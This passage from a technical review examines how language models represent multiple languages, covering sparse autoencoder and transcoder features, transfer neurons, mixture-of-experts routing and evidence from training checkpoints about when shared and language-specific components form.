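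Dumas and colleagues' patching results leave the question open, because averaging over languages would also work if the model first converted every word into English. A better test is to *steer* a model by adding a vector for a topic or sentiment to its residual stream, and to compare vectors from English with vectors from other languages. Schut and colleagues computed vectors from example sentences in each language and used them to make models write about a topic. The English vectors generally worked best, even when the output was in another language. Wu and colleagues steered Llama-3's Spanish and Chinese texts towards positive or negative sentiment and found English vectors about as effective as those from the text's own language.

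Either result could occur in a shared concept space that leans towards English. An English steering vector might work better because the model's reasoning is closer to English, or because the model has seen more English and represents the concept more accurately in it. Repeating the steering experiments on Baichuan-2 and BLOOM would show whether the advantage follows the dominant training language, but not which explanation is right, since a model's dominant language is also the one it has seen most.

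## Sparse features, transfer neurons and expert routing

If the shared middle layers represent a sentence as concepts plus a language offset, some part of the model must write that offset into the residual stream, and some part must later combine it with a concept to produce a French word instead of an English one. These steps are hard to trace through single neurons because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Researchers have therefore split neurons' activity into finer units, scored neurons by the direction in which they push the residual stream, and studied models whose feed-forward blocks consist of many separate parts, called experts.

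### Splitting activity into features

A *sparse autoencoder* is a small extra network that researchers train on the activations of a finished model. It takes an activation vector x, computes a much longer list of numbers f, and rebuilds x from that list:

f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training adjusts the weights so that the rebuilt vector x̂ is close to x and most entries of f are zero. Each entry of f is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of W₂ is that feature's direction. For example, the autoencoders that the research group EleutherAI released for Llama 3.2 1B describe a vector of 2,048 numbers with about 131,000 features, at most 32 of which can be active on a token. If the method works, a neuron that responds to both academic citations and Korean text will contribute to separate features for the two.

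A *transcoder* imitates the computation of a feed-forward block by predicting the block's output from its input. In a *cross-layer transcoder*, a feature in one layer can contribute to the predicted output of that layer and every later one. Researchers can replace the model's feed-forward blocks with the transcoder and trace an *attribution graph*, which shows how the transcoder's features influence each other and the final prediction.

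Neither tool rebuilds the activations exactly. In an attribution graph, researchers add the difference back as an error term, which preserves the model's output on that prompt but has no interpretation.

### The opposite of "small" in three languages

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) studies Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku using a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. The researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and ended each prompt with an opening quotation mark so that the next token had to be the answer.

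The main steps are the same in all three graphs. At the word for "small", features in the early layers represent small size. At the last token, features in the middle layers represent the request for an opposite. Together these activate features for largeness, which also respond in many languages. Meanwhile, features in the first few layers at the last token detect the language from cues such as an opening quotation mark in a French text. They activate features that turn largeness into a word in that language, such as "grand" in French.

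Of the 27 features in the shared groups, 20 were active on all three prompts. Only 10 remained in all three graphs after the researchers removed features with little influence on the answer. The languages therefore share most of these features, but the features' influence on the answer varies by language.

An attribution graph describes the substitute model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing features in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself:

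| Part replaced | Where | Replacement | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Middle layers, last token | "Synonym" features from an English prompt | A synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| Concept | Early features, at the word "small" | "Hot" features from an English prompt | The opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language |
| Output language | First few layers, last token | Language features from another language | The opposite of "small" in the new language |

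Dumas and colleagues had already changed the concept and the output language separately by copying whole vectors. The feature swaps show that the operation can be changed separately too. They are also good evidence that the languages share features, because features taken from English prompts produced correct French and Chinese answers.

To swap opposite for synonym, however, the researchers had to set the synonym features to six times their usual activation, although the answer began to change at about the same strength (four times) in every language. The graph also can't explain the crucial step from "small" and "opposite" to "large". The "opposite" features seem to work by changing which tokens the attention heads attend to, and the method takes the attention pattern as given. Lindsey and colleagues add that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they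 tried, and that the published examples are successes.

The researchers also made a broader measurement that depends less on chosen examples. They took paragraphs on many topics with French and Chinese translations, and recorded which features were active anywhere in each version. For each pair of translations, they divided the number of features active in both by the number active in either, and compared the result with that for unrelated paragraphs. Translations shared many more features in the middle layers than near the beginning or end. The sharing was greater in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between Chinese and the other two languages, which use a different script. The comparison covers only two models, so it doesn't establish how sharing grows with size.

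The features for largeness respond in many languages, but they often push more strongly towards the English words "large" and "big" than towards their equivalents. Other languages therefore depend more on features that select the output language. English quotation marks work mostly by suppressing features that would otherwise suppress the English word. Lindsey and colleagues describe English as the default output, which fits the small number of English neurons that LAPE finds.

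Similarly, *The Same but Different*, a case study of English and Chinese models, reports that models use the same circuit for a grammatical process that both languages share.

### Changing the mix of training languages

In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained their own models to test whether shared features depend on having a dominant language in training, which can't be determined from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each model had 12 layers and about 178 million parameters. English made up 20%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the training data, and German, French, Arabic and Chinese split the rest equally. All the models used the same vocabulary, built from equal amounts of text in the five languages.

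They then trained a cross-layer transcoder for each model and scored every feature using the same entropy as LAPE, scaled so that 0 means the feature is active in only one language and 1 means it is equally active in all five. When averaging the scores in each layer, they gave more weight to features that are active more often.

With every mixture, the average score was fairly low in the early layers, rose sharply in the middle and fell towards the output. Llama-3.2-1B showed the same pattern, as did a model trained on equal parts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese with no English, whose scores peaked in layers 5 and 6. Shared middle layers can therefore form without English or any other dominant language. English can still affect them, since the overlap between English features and those of the other languages rose from 77% to 84% as the share of English in the data grew.

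Four-layer models had similar scores throughout. Harrasse and colleagues suggest that the pattern appears only above a minimum model size. The four-layer models also had fewer parameters and were trained on simple children's stories instead of web text, so depth might not be the cause.

In the late layers of the 12-layer models, each language has a few features that are active on at least half of its tokens. When the researchers zeroed these features for one language and added those of another, the correct word in the new language rose sharply in the model's ranking, but it usually reached first place only after further changes. These features therefore control much of the choice of language, but not all of it.

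The graphs trace the late features' input to early features and token embeddings. This fits the explanation that early layers write a language signal into the residual stream and late layers read it. The evidence is not conclusive, because a cross-layer transcoder allows an early feature to contribute directly to every later block. If neurons in the middle layers renew the signal, the transcoder may attribute their contribution to the early feature.

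Harrasse and colleagues also found early features that indicate the output language after a quotation mark, as in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but not consistently in other contexts. The part of the "small" circuit that detects language may therefore depend partly on the quotation marks in the prompts.

To find out why models perform worse in some languages, researchers trained a model further on Arabic, Chinese or German and compared its features before and after. The largest changes were in the late layers, which suggests that the models were worse at expressing shared concepts in these languages than at forming them. Arabic had an additional problem near the input, because the vocabulary often split its words into small fragments that the first layers had to reassemble.

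The transcoders reproduced just over 70% of the variation in the feed-forward outputs. Their replacement scores, which measure how much of the traced influence passes through features instead of error terms, were between 0.75 and 0.8. The variation they missed may not be a representative sample. A rare feature, such as one for a construction found only in Arabic, adds little to the total error, so training does little to make the transcoder represent it. The middle layers could then look more shared across languages than they are.

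### Where language-specific features lie

A study of Llama 3.2 1B seems to contradict the pattern of language-specific features at both ends of the network. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) applied an adapted form of LAPE to sparse autoencoder features from the outputs of the model's feed-forward blocks. They classified 540 of about two million features as specific to one of 15 languages. Most of these were in the middle to late layers, and two Gemma 2 models showed a similar trend. Features shared by two to eight languages were in roughly the same layers, while those shared by nine or more were mainly in the early to middle layers.

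Much of the conflict probably comes from Andrylie and colleagues' selection rule. They kept a feature only if, in at least one language, it was active on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of texts. Harrasse and colleagues found that language-specific features in the early layers often stand for single tokens. A feature for the French word "dans" ("in") is specific to French, but it would fail the frequency test. Both studies can be right if early layers contain many features for single words of one language, and later layers contain features that are active through most of a text in that language.

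Language-specific features and neurons can also appear in different layers. The direction for a language may be spread over so many neurons, perhaps hundreds, that none of them passes LAPE's cut-off, and a neuron that contributes to several features may look unspecific even if one of those features is specific to a single language. But this doesn't seem to explain why the features here are concentrated in late layers, because Andrylie and colleagues found that language-specific neurons in the same model were distributed in much the same way.

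The neuron selection method may matter more. In *NeuronMoE*, Li and Yanaka (2026) used average precision on the related Llama-3.2-3B and found 342 neurons specific to English or Greek in the first layer but only 7 in layer 10. LAPE and average precision had already given different results for the early layers of BLOOM, and they seem to do so again in the Llama 3 family.

Andrylie and colleagues tested their features by subtracting them from the feed-forward outputs in all layers at once. This raised perplexity mainly in the target language and harmed other languages less than suppressing LAPE neurons did. The comparison is approximate because the same scaling factor may not produce an equally strong intervention on features and neurons. Adding a language's features had little effect on that language but could disrupt the others. When the model wrote without a prompt, adding them often changed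 the language of its output, although stronger settings made more of the text incoherent.

Counting active features also identified the language of a text almost as well as fastText, a standard classifier, while counting neurons did poorly. But in Gemma 2, features and neurons performed about equally well. Some features also respond to languages other than the one they are labeled with. One "Turkish" feature responds to verb endings in Romance languages, and a "Japanese" one responds strongly to parts of Bulgarian words.

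Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, instead studied the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each feature and language, they took the feature's average activation on that language and subtracted its average on nine other languages. They ranked the features separately in every layer, so their method always finds candidates in the middle layers and can't show where language-specific features are most common.

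Language-specific features are likely to appear in the residual stream. An autoencoder trained on a feed-forward block's output describes what that block adds, while one trained on the residual stream can also pick up a language signal from any earlier layer. For example, one feature in layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B is highly active on Chinese and barely active on the other languages tested.

To remove a feature with direction d, scaled to length 1, Deng and colleagues subtracted the part of the vector x that lies along it:

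x′ = x − (d·x)d

Removing a language's top two features raised the model's loss much more on text in that language than on other text, and the size of this effect depended heavily on the layer. In some layers, removing two French features together raised the loss on French text by more than the sum of the increases from removing each alone, while the effects on Spanish and Japanese roughly added up. Neurons selected by the distribution-overlap method showed the same redundancy. In six layers, the second French feature was also one of the top two Spanish features, so the two languages are not fully separate. Subtracting a feature's direction can also affect concepts unrelated to language, because in superposition other features may lie partly along the same direction.

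These features respond to context as well as to words. Deng and colleagues put French and Korean nouns at the end of Spanish sentences. The Spanish feature was more active on these nouns than when they appeared alone, and the feature for the nouns' own language was less active, especially in deeper layers. The changes were larger for French nouns than for Korean ones. The test used only five sentences per language, but the result agrees with Martins and Dunn's finding that ambiguous sentences take on language information from the sentence before them.

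### Neurons that move text into and out of the shared space

*The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (Tezuka and Inoue, 2025) proposes that particular neurons in the feed-forward blocks move vectors between language-specific regions and a shared region by adding their output rows to the residual stream. Type 1 neurons move a sentence's vectors from its own language's region into the shared one, and type 2 neurons move them back out. Tezuka and Inoue tested the hypothesis on Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Aya Expanse 8B, using Japanese, Korean, Dutch and Italian.

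They scored each neuron by how much closer it brings a vector to a target point C:

score = average of [cos(h + αv, C) − cos(h, C)]

Here h is the residual stream vector just before the feed-forward block, α is the neuron's activation (the product gⱼuⱼ) and v is the row of W₂ that α scales. For type 1, C is the average of the vectors for English sentences and their translations into the language being studied, and the search covers layers 1 to 20. For type 2, C is the average vector for that language alone, and the search covers layers 21 to 32. The 1,000 highest-scoring neurons were kept for each type, about 0.2% of the total.

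The researchers then measured how language-specific these neurons are with the *correlation ratio*, the share of the variation in a neuron's activation that depends on whether the sentence is in the given language. It runs from 0 to 1. These are the averages for Llama 3 8B:

| Neurons | Japanese | Korean | Dutch | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1, top 1,000 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Type 1, top 10 | 0.38 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
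| Type 2, top 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Type 2, top 10 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.32 | 0.30 |

Type 1 neurons are mostly not language-specific, except for Japanese. Type 2 neurons are moderately specific as a group, and the highest-scoring ones are much more specific. Tezuka and Inoue's explanation is that all languages enter the same shared region, so they can use many of the same neurons, but each leaves for a different place. The overlaps between languages support this. Dutch and Italian share about 860 of their 1,000 type 1 neurons and about 680 of their type 2 neurons. Japanese and Dutch share about 560 type 1 neurons and 370 type 2 neurons.

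This suggests that some of the language-specific neurons other methods find near the output may be type 2 neurons. It also suggests that a search for language-specific neurons will miss many of the neurons near the input that help move sentences into the shared region. A neuron that does this for Korean, Dutch and Italian is active in all three languages, so LAPE leaves it out.

When Tezuka and Inoue zeroed the type 1 neurons, translations became much less distinguishable from unrelated sentences in the middle layers, while zeroing 1,000 random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect. They also tested Llama 3 8B on factual questions that it had originally answered fairly well, with an average score of about 0.65 out of 1. Zeroing the type 1 neurons lowered the score by 0.49 in Italian, 0.41 in Dutch, 0.15 in Japanese and 0.06 in Korean. Zeroing random neurons lowered it by at most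 0.04.

The type 1 neurons clearly matter, but turning them off hurt answers in Dutch and Italian the most, which is a problem for the hypothesis that they matter mainly for moving sentences into the shared region. Dutch and Italian start out close to English, so they should need the least help to reach that region, and turning the neurons off also disturbed their similarity to English the least. If the hypothesis were right, Japanese and Korean should have lost more.

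One possible explanation is the target point. An average over many sentences consists mainly of what all texts share, plus the language offset. A neuron could therefore get a high type 1 score by adding the shared part, without moving a sentence from one language towards another, and zeroing it could harm the model generally. Measuring how much the same neurons matter for English questions would help to separate the two explanations.

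This objection applies less to the type 2 result, because the top neurons' activity does depend on the language. But the fixed boundary after layer 20 determines in advance which type of neuron each layer can contain. The scoring also assumes that the shared region is centred on English, at least in part, so the experiment can't test whether it is.

### Routing in mixture-of-experts models

Many recent models have *mixture-of-experts* layers, which replace one feed-forward block with many separate ones, called experts. A small component called the router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. The layer then adds up their weighted outputs. Researchers can read the router's choices directly, without an autoencoder and its reconstruction error.

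In *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared how four models route English sentences and their translations into 12 languages. They averaged the routing weights over each sentence and measured how much each translation's distribution differed from the English one, correcting for the router's tendency to concentrate on fewer experts in later layers. The difference was generally large in the first and last layers and small in between.

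The pattern was clearest in Qwen3-30B-A3B. In OLMoE, which was trained on English, most languages did not follow it, although French and Chinese did. Phi-3.5-MoE showed it only when the first two layers were excluded, because its first layer sends every language to the same few experts. In GPT-OSS-20B, the differences were larger in the first layers than in the last, while the other models showed the reverse.

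The models tended to score better on a reading test in languages whose middle-layer routing was closer to that of English. The correlation between routing difference from English and accuracy was between −0.80 and −0.95 in OLMoE's middle layers, but only between −0.40 and −0.60 in GPT-OSS-20B's. Routing for Bambara, a language in which the models perform very poorly, stayed far from that of English throughout. The correlation doesn't show that similar routing causes good performance, since more training data in a language could produce both.

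Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, tested what the experts do by preventing the router from choosing them. They worked with Qwen3-30B-A3B and called an expert exclusive to a language if that language accounted for most of its use. They then masked each language's exclusive experts in the early, middle or late layers while the model solved school mathematics problems in that language. The first three columns below give accuracy, and the last gives the average share of answers in the right language:

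| Experts masked | Bengali | Swahili | Average of six others | Right language, all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8% | 54.8% | 89.4% | 90.9% |
| Early layers | 53.6% | 6.8% | 87.4% | 92.0% |
| Middle layers | 84.0% | 48.0% | 89.5% | 90.6% |
| Late layers | 72.4% | 20.4% | 89.1% | 56.9% |

Masking early experts made the model misread the problems but did not change the language of its answers. The damage was almost entirely in Bengali and Swahili, so there is strong evidence only for those two languages that early experts are necessary for understanding. Masking late experts had the clearest effect in French. The share of answers in French fell from 88.0% to 3.6%, but accuracy rose slightly, from 86.4% to 88.0%, so the model could still understand and solve the problems. Masking another language's early or late experts made little difference.

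This is some of the best evidence for dividing the network into early layers that process the input language and late layers that determine the output language, because it tests them separately. The small effect in the middle layers is harder to interpret. They contain the fewest exclusive experts, so the intervention removed the least there, though the Swahili score still fell by 6.8 points.

English and Chinese have the most exclusive experts in this model, but English almost always has the fewest language-specific neurons. One likely reason is that developers often train the router to spread tokens evenly over the experts. With training data mostly in a few languages, as Bandarkar and colleagues suggest for English, this would create many experts for those languages. The number of exclusive experts therefore partly reflects the training method. Each expert also contains many neurons, so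 two languages that share an expert may still depend on different neurons within it.

Bandarkar and colleagues also looked for experts with other specialities. They counted an expert as specialised if the share of tokens it processed was at least 30 percentage points higher on a particular language or subject than on general English text. No expert that specialised in languages other than English also specialised in mathematics or medicine. The lack of overlap is less striking because the threshold is strict, selecting only nine mathematics experts across the 16 middle layers of GPT-OSS-20B.

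They then made each model's router favour the middle-layer experts that the model uses for mathematics in English, and tested each model in ten other languages. Average accuracy rose from 76.4% to 78.0% in Qwen3, from 57.5% to 58.9% in Phi-3.5-MoE and from 68.9% to 71.5% in GPT-OSS-20B. They tuned the settings for each model. Accuracy still fell in some languages, including a drop of 4.4 points for Thai in Qwen3. Applying the change slightly outside the middle layers lowered performance.

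Chen and colleagues got a similar result by steering Qwen3's middle layers towards shared experts associated with English. Average accuracy in six other languages rose by 1.9 points. Most of the gain came from Swahili, which rose from 52.8% to 60.0%, while Japanese and German did not change. At least for Swahili, some of the model's weakness therefore seems to come from underusing experts it already has.

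## Training checkpoints: how shared and specific parts develop

Researchers can find concepts shared across languages in the middle layers of a finished model, but they can't tell from that model alone how the sharing developed. The model might first learn a separate representation of "house" for each language and merge them later, or it might learn one representation early and connect each language to it. Because both processes could produce the same network, researchers distinguish them by examining *checkpoints*, which are copies of the weights that developers save at intervals during training.

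Few multilingual models have public checkpoints. Most studies use BLOOM, which has only about four to eight for each model size, and some of the files are faulty. Wang, Minervini and Ponti (2024), in *Probing the Emergence of Cross-lingual Alignment during LLM Training*, found that BLOOM-560M's files for training steps (updates of the weights) 10,000 and 500,000 were duplicates. They also reported that, late in the training of two BLOOM models, languages stopped sharing neurons and performance fell even in English. They thought this could be a real instability or an error in the saved files. Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, excluded two checkpoints each of BLOOM-560M and BLOOM-7B1 because they appeared to be corrupted.

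### Language identity becomes harder to read

Besides studying those two BLOOM models, Riemenschneider and Frank trained their own model, with 257 million parameters, on equal amounts of text in 16 languages. They saved checkpoints much more often, especially at the start of training.

Riemenschneider and Frank took the vector of one random token from each sentence and trained a linear classifier to identify the language. At step 1,000, the classifier did well in every layer of BLOOM-560M. At step 400,000, its accuracy was 57% in the first layer, rose until layer 5, fell until layer 14 and then recovered to about its earlier level in the last layers. The overall trend was the same in the other two models. They suggest that the layers take on different roles during training, and that the last ones keep the language information needed to predict the next token.

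The middle layers may still contain this information despite the lower accuracy. Martins and Dunn could identify the language in every layer of Llama 3.2 1B, but they averaged over whole sentences and had thousands of training sentences per language. Riemenschneider and Frank used single tokens and 80 training sentences per language, so their classifier could detect only information that was easy to extract. If the concept part of a vector grows during training while the language offset stays the same size, the language becomes harder to identify from one token, even though the information is still there.

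### Neurons for the same concept in several languages

To follow individual concepts, Riemenschneider and Frank chose 200 word senses, such as "earthquake" and "joy". For each sense, they collected English sentences with and without the concept and machine-translated them into the model's other languages. They then scored every feed-forward neuron in BLOOM-560M by average precision, the measure Kojima and colleagues had used to find language neurons. A high score for "earthquake" means that the neuron's output separates sentences about earthquakes from other sentences in the same language.

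At step 1,000, the scores in different languages agreed only weakly. Agreement rose substantially by step 100,000 and then hardly changed. At the later checkpoints, two languages shared on average about 83 of their top 500 neurons for a concept. Two random sets of 500 neurons would share two or three.

Early in training, these neurons were most concentrated in the first layer, where a neuron can respond to the word itself. By step 100,000, new concentrations had appeared from layer 10 onwards, and the overlap between languages was growing mainly in layers 10 to 17 of the 24.

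Shared spelling explains only part of the overlap. Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu, which belong to one family but use four different scripts, had similar neurons. In the researchers' own model, languages grouped first by script. By step 512, they also grouped by family. Germanic and Romance languages were more similar to each other than to the African languages in the sample, although all of them use the Latin alphabet.

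Riemenschneider and Frank also tested how these neurons affect the text a model generates. They held a concept's top 500 neurons at the median values those neurons had on sentences containing the concept, and gave the model only the marker that begins a text. At step 10,000, when they did this with the earthquake neurons they had found using Spanish sentences, the model wrote Spanish text about tremors. At step 400,000, the same procedure produced English text, beginning "Strong earthquakes occurred in Japan on Saturday." Across all 200 concepts, the output was mainly Spanish at the earlier checkpoint and mainly English at the later one.

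This suggests the later neurons encode the concept with much less information about the language. It doesn't show that the concept is stored in English, because English may just be the model's default output language. Without any intervention, the larger BLOOM-1b7 wrote English more often than any of the other five languages Kojima and colleagues tested.

This experiment has two weaknesses. First, the researchers counted the languages of the texts but gave only examples to show that the texts were about the right concept. Some of these examples are unconvincing. One "earthquake" text, from a late checkpoint and neurons found with Chinese sentences, mentions risk to a city but no earthquake in the part that is printed. Second, neurons found with Swahili sentences produced almost no Swahili at any checkpoint. Either Swahili never had its own stage, or the model was never good enough at Swahili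 to reveal one.

### Does separation come first?

In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) found little sign of a separate stage. They studied 26 checkpoints of EuroLLM-1.7B, a model trained on 4 trillion tokens of mainly European languages. For most of its training, English made up half the data, Spanish and French about 6% each, Chinese 3–4%, Russian and Polish 2–3% each, and Estonian and Finnish about 1% each.

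They used the patching method of Dumas and colleagues. For example, they inserted the averaged vector for "mill" into a prompt that asks for the English translation of the Estonian word for "skirt". None of the vectors in the average came from prompts involving Estonian or English. The patch succeeded only if the model wrote the whole word "mill" correctly. They did this for 256 pairs of nouns, with English, Russian and Chinese as the output languages.

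Patching worked from early in training. For most language pairs, the model produced the inserted concept at least about as often as it translated the same word correctly without patching. Körner and colleagues also tried vectors from prompts that only copied English words. If the model had formed English concepts first and connected other languages later, these vectors should have started working much earlier than the multilingual averages. Early in training, the English vectors worked best for English output, but the averages worked nearly as well. For Russian and Chinese output, the averages worked as well or better. They conclude that language-specific concept spaces "do not strongly precede" shared ones.

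Much of the disagreement with Riemenschneider and Frank may be due to timing. EuroLLM's first checkpoint comes after about 48 billion tokens. BLOOM-560M had processed about 5 billion tokens at step 10,000, when Spanish neurons still produced Spanish. By step 100,000 it had processed about 50 billion, and agreement between languages had almost stopped rising. A separate stage in EuroLLM could therefore have ended before its first checkpoint. Körner and colleagues raise the same problem for Apertus 8B, whose first checkpoint comes after 210 billion tokens. Patching already worked at that checkpoint and barely improved afterwards.

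Early in training, some sparse features are shared across languages and others are language-specific. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) studied the middle layer of BLOOM-1B after 6, 55 and 341 billion training tokens. The researchers used a *crosscoder*, a sparse autoencoder trained on several checkpoints at once, to follow each feature across them. They then estimated how much each feature helped the model choose a verb form that agrees with its subject.

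At 6 billion tokens, some important features worked in only one language, including one that detects the main verb in English. Some grammar was already shared, because Bayazit and colleagues list a feature for relative pronouns in five languages that was about equally important at all three checkpoints. However, they describe the shared features of this stage as punctuation detectors.

Sharing did not increase steadily either. For each language, the researchers took the ten features that mattered most for agreement and counted how many were the same in other languages. For English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, the overlap fell slightly between 6 and 55 billion tokens and was clearly higher at 341 billion. With only ten features per language, the dip could be noise. Hindi and Arabic shared much less, and most of the features Hindi did share were punctuation features. The researchers think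 these two languages shared less because their agreement is more complex. In Hindi, for example, a verb can agree with its object.

### Better translation or different behaviour?

Patching often made EuroLLM's translations more accurate. Körner and colleagues had native speakers check the output and found that some of the gains have explanations other than the averaged concept being clearer than the one the model forms from a single word.

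Patching can help the model choose between meanings. The French "avocat" can mean "lawyer" or "avocado", so without patching the model could answer "avocado" when the test expected "attorney". Averaging over many languages removes this ambiguity because most of them have different words for the two. Patching can also prevent copying. Without it, the model copied the French "tour" as the English "tour", but with it, the model produced the correct "tower". The model may have been able to translate both words all along. For the rarest French and Spanish words, patching made translation into English worse.

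The checks also showed that exact accuracy understates what the model has learned. Wrong answers were more often partly right than completely wrong, such as "dress" for "skirt" or "drink" for "liquor". The proportion of completely wrong answers stayed stable or fell during training, so the shared representations seem to become more precise after they first appear.

How well patching worked depended much more on the output language than on the input language. The gains were largest for English, smaller for Chinese and smallest for Russian, in line with their shares of the training data. This fits the evidence from transcoders that, in weaker languages, models are worse at expressing shared concepts than at forming them.

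Ordinary translation improved in the last 10% of training, especially for Polish, Russian, Finnish and Estonian. Körner and colleagues credit a new set of translated texts that link many languages directly instead of mainly through English. But the developers also raised the proportion of high-quality text from 9% to 34% and reduced the proportion of English, so it's unclear from the checkpoints which change helped.

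### The compression account

Riemenschneider and Frank explain sharing as compression. Early in training, a model can store "house", "casa" and "Haus" separately. Because its number of parameters is limited, it has less spare capacity as it learns more, and merging the duplicates frees capacity for other things. On this view, limited capacity helps create the shared middle layers.

The order of events in BLOOM-560M fits this account, as does the later reorganisation in BLOOM-1B, where features became more shared after accuracy had levelled off. Riemenschneider and Frank also measured how well a concept's neuron scores in one language predict its scores in another, using mutual information, and found that this rose along with the overlap. This shows that the representations became more redundant, but not that a lack of room caused the change.

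Sharing could also arise in a model with room for separate features, because a feature learned from abundant English text may help the model predict Spanish text, and training could favour reusing it. Reuse and compression can both lead from separate features to shared ones, so the order of changes across checkpoints can't distinguish between the two explanations.

Model size offers a better test of whether limited capacity drives sharing. If it does, smaller models should share more across languages than larger ones trained on the same text. Zeng, Han and colleagues (2024) found the opposite in *Converging to a Lingua Franca*, which compared neuron activations on Bible verses in different languages across five BLOOM models with 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters. In larger models, the activations depended less on the language and more on the meaning. Lindsey and colleagues likewise found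 more sharing in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model.

Wang and colleagues' results seem to support compression, because the smallest of their three BLOOM models had the highest overlap between languages for most of training. But they compared the 50 most informative dimensions in each model, regardless of vector length. Two random sets of 50 would overlap by 4.9% on average in the smallest model, with 1,024 dimensions, but by only 2.4% in the largest, with 2,048. For some grammatical properties, such as case and mood, the overlap in the finished small model was only 7% or 8%, so chance could account for much of it.

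These results count against the simple version of the account, in which limited capacity is the only reason models share parts across languages, but they don't rule out that it contributes. A larger model also learns more from the same text, which could increase sharing enough to hide any reduction caused by the extra capacity. The evidence against the account would be stronger if a model with far more capacity than it needed merged its languages as early and as fully as a small model that performed equally well.

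### Removing a language and removing a subject

Languages can share concepts and still each have neurons of their own. Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detachable*, propose that a function gets separate neurons only if its training text uses largely different tokens from other text. They compared English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code with four groups of school and university subjects, all in English. They used instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, which the models' developers had trained further to follow requests.

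For each neuron, they calculated what share of its activity belongs to one category d:

share = M_d / Σ M

Here M_d is the neuron's average absolute activation on category d, and the sum covers all four languages (counting code as a language) or all four subjects. In each model, between 0.65% and 1.14% of the neurons had more than 60% of their activity in one language. None of the 939,008 neurons in the three models exceeded 60% for any one subject, although a classifier could identify the subject from the activations with over 85% accuracy.

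The researchers then zeroed the 2% of neurons most selective for each category and subtracted the effect of zeroing random neurons. Loss on the target language rose by an average of 1.8 to 3.4 nats, depending on the model, which multiplies perplexity by 6 to 29. The average effect on the other languages was close to zero. Accuracy fell by an average of 12 to 18 points on the target subject and 3 to 8 points on the other subjects.

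This contrast is partly due to the measurements. Armstrong and colleagues tested languages by how well the model predicted text, and subjects by multiple-choice accuracy. Language neurons usually affect text prediction much more than multiple-choice answers, so using the same test for both might have shown a smaller difference. The languages are also easy to separate because they include no close pair such as Spanish and Portuguese. The small overlap between the selected sets is expected too, because a neuron with most of its activity on Chinese can't also have most of it on Spanish.

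Even neurons that look separate can have other uses. Zeroing the code neurons lowered accuracy on school mathematics by 16 to 24 points more than zeroing random neurons did, even though the problems are written in English. Zeroing the Spanish neurons lowered accuracy by 4 points at most.

Armstrong and colleagues attribute the difference to training. Biology and physics questions use much of the same English vocabulary, so they update many of the same neurons, while Chinese text updates largely different ones. This is plausible, but they did not train any models to test it. The neurons might also look separate because the test texts contain different tokens. A direct test of the explanation would be to train one model on ordinary text and another on the same text with a separate vocabulary for biology.

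### Does later training move language-specific neurons?

In the instruction-tuned models, Armstrong and colleagues found Spanish and Chinese neurons mainly in the final layers, while English and code neurons were spread more evenly across layers. Tang and colleagues, by contrast, had found language-specific neurons mainly in the first and last layers of LLaMA-2. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning moves the processing of the input language into shared neurons and leaves the language-specific neurons near the output.

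They did not test any model before instruction tuning. BLOOM 7B had no instruction tuning, and almost all of its LAPE neurons are also in the late layers. Language-specific neurons can therefore concentrate in the late layers without instruction tuning, although tuning could still increase this concentration in some models.

Zhang and colleagues compared the same model before and after further training. They used *multilingual alignment*, which trains a model to reason in other languages as it does in English. The model wrote several answers to each mathematics problem in a language such as German. A translation model scored how well each answer matched the English one, and the training favoured the better matches. In one experiment, they aligned only Chinese and German with English. Average accuracy over ten languages rose from 57.8% to 63.6%. Some of the largest gains were in languages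 not used for alignment, such as French, which rose from 56.8% to 69.2%.

The neurons changed much less. Chinese and German lost an average of 37 language-specific neurons and gained 232 that they share with some other languages. The remaining languages lost an average of 36 and gained 205. These changes amount to about 6% of a typical language's specific neurons and 10% to 12% of its shared ones. The two changes are not independent evidence, because the method always selects 1% of neurons, so a fall in one group tends to go with a rise in the other.

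When the researchers compared the model before and after alignment, 95.6% of the language-specific neurons were the same. The neurons selected using two different sets of mathematics problems overlapped by 81%, so the choice of test text changed the selection more than the training did. Alignment slightly changed the distribution of neuron types across layers. The early layers gained both language-specific and shared language neurons, while the last layer lost some of both and gained neurons that are active in every language.

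*One Model to Translate Them All?* (2026) fine-tuned an instruction-tuned model to translate and found that the number of language-specific neurons increased, mainly near the embedding layer at the model's input, while the middle layers remained largely shared. Further training therefore does not always shift language-specific neurons towards the output.

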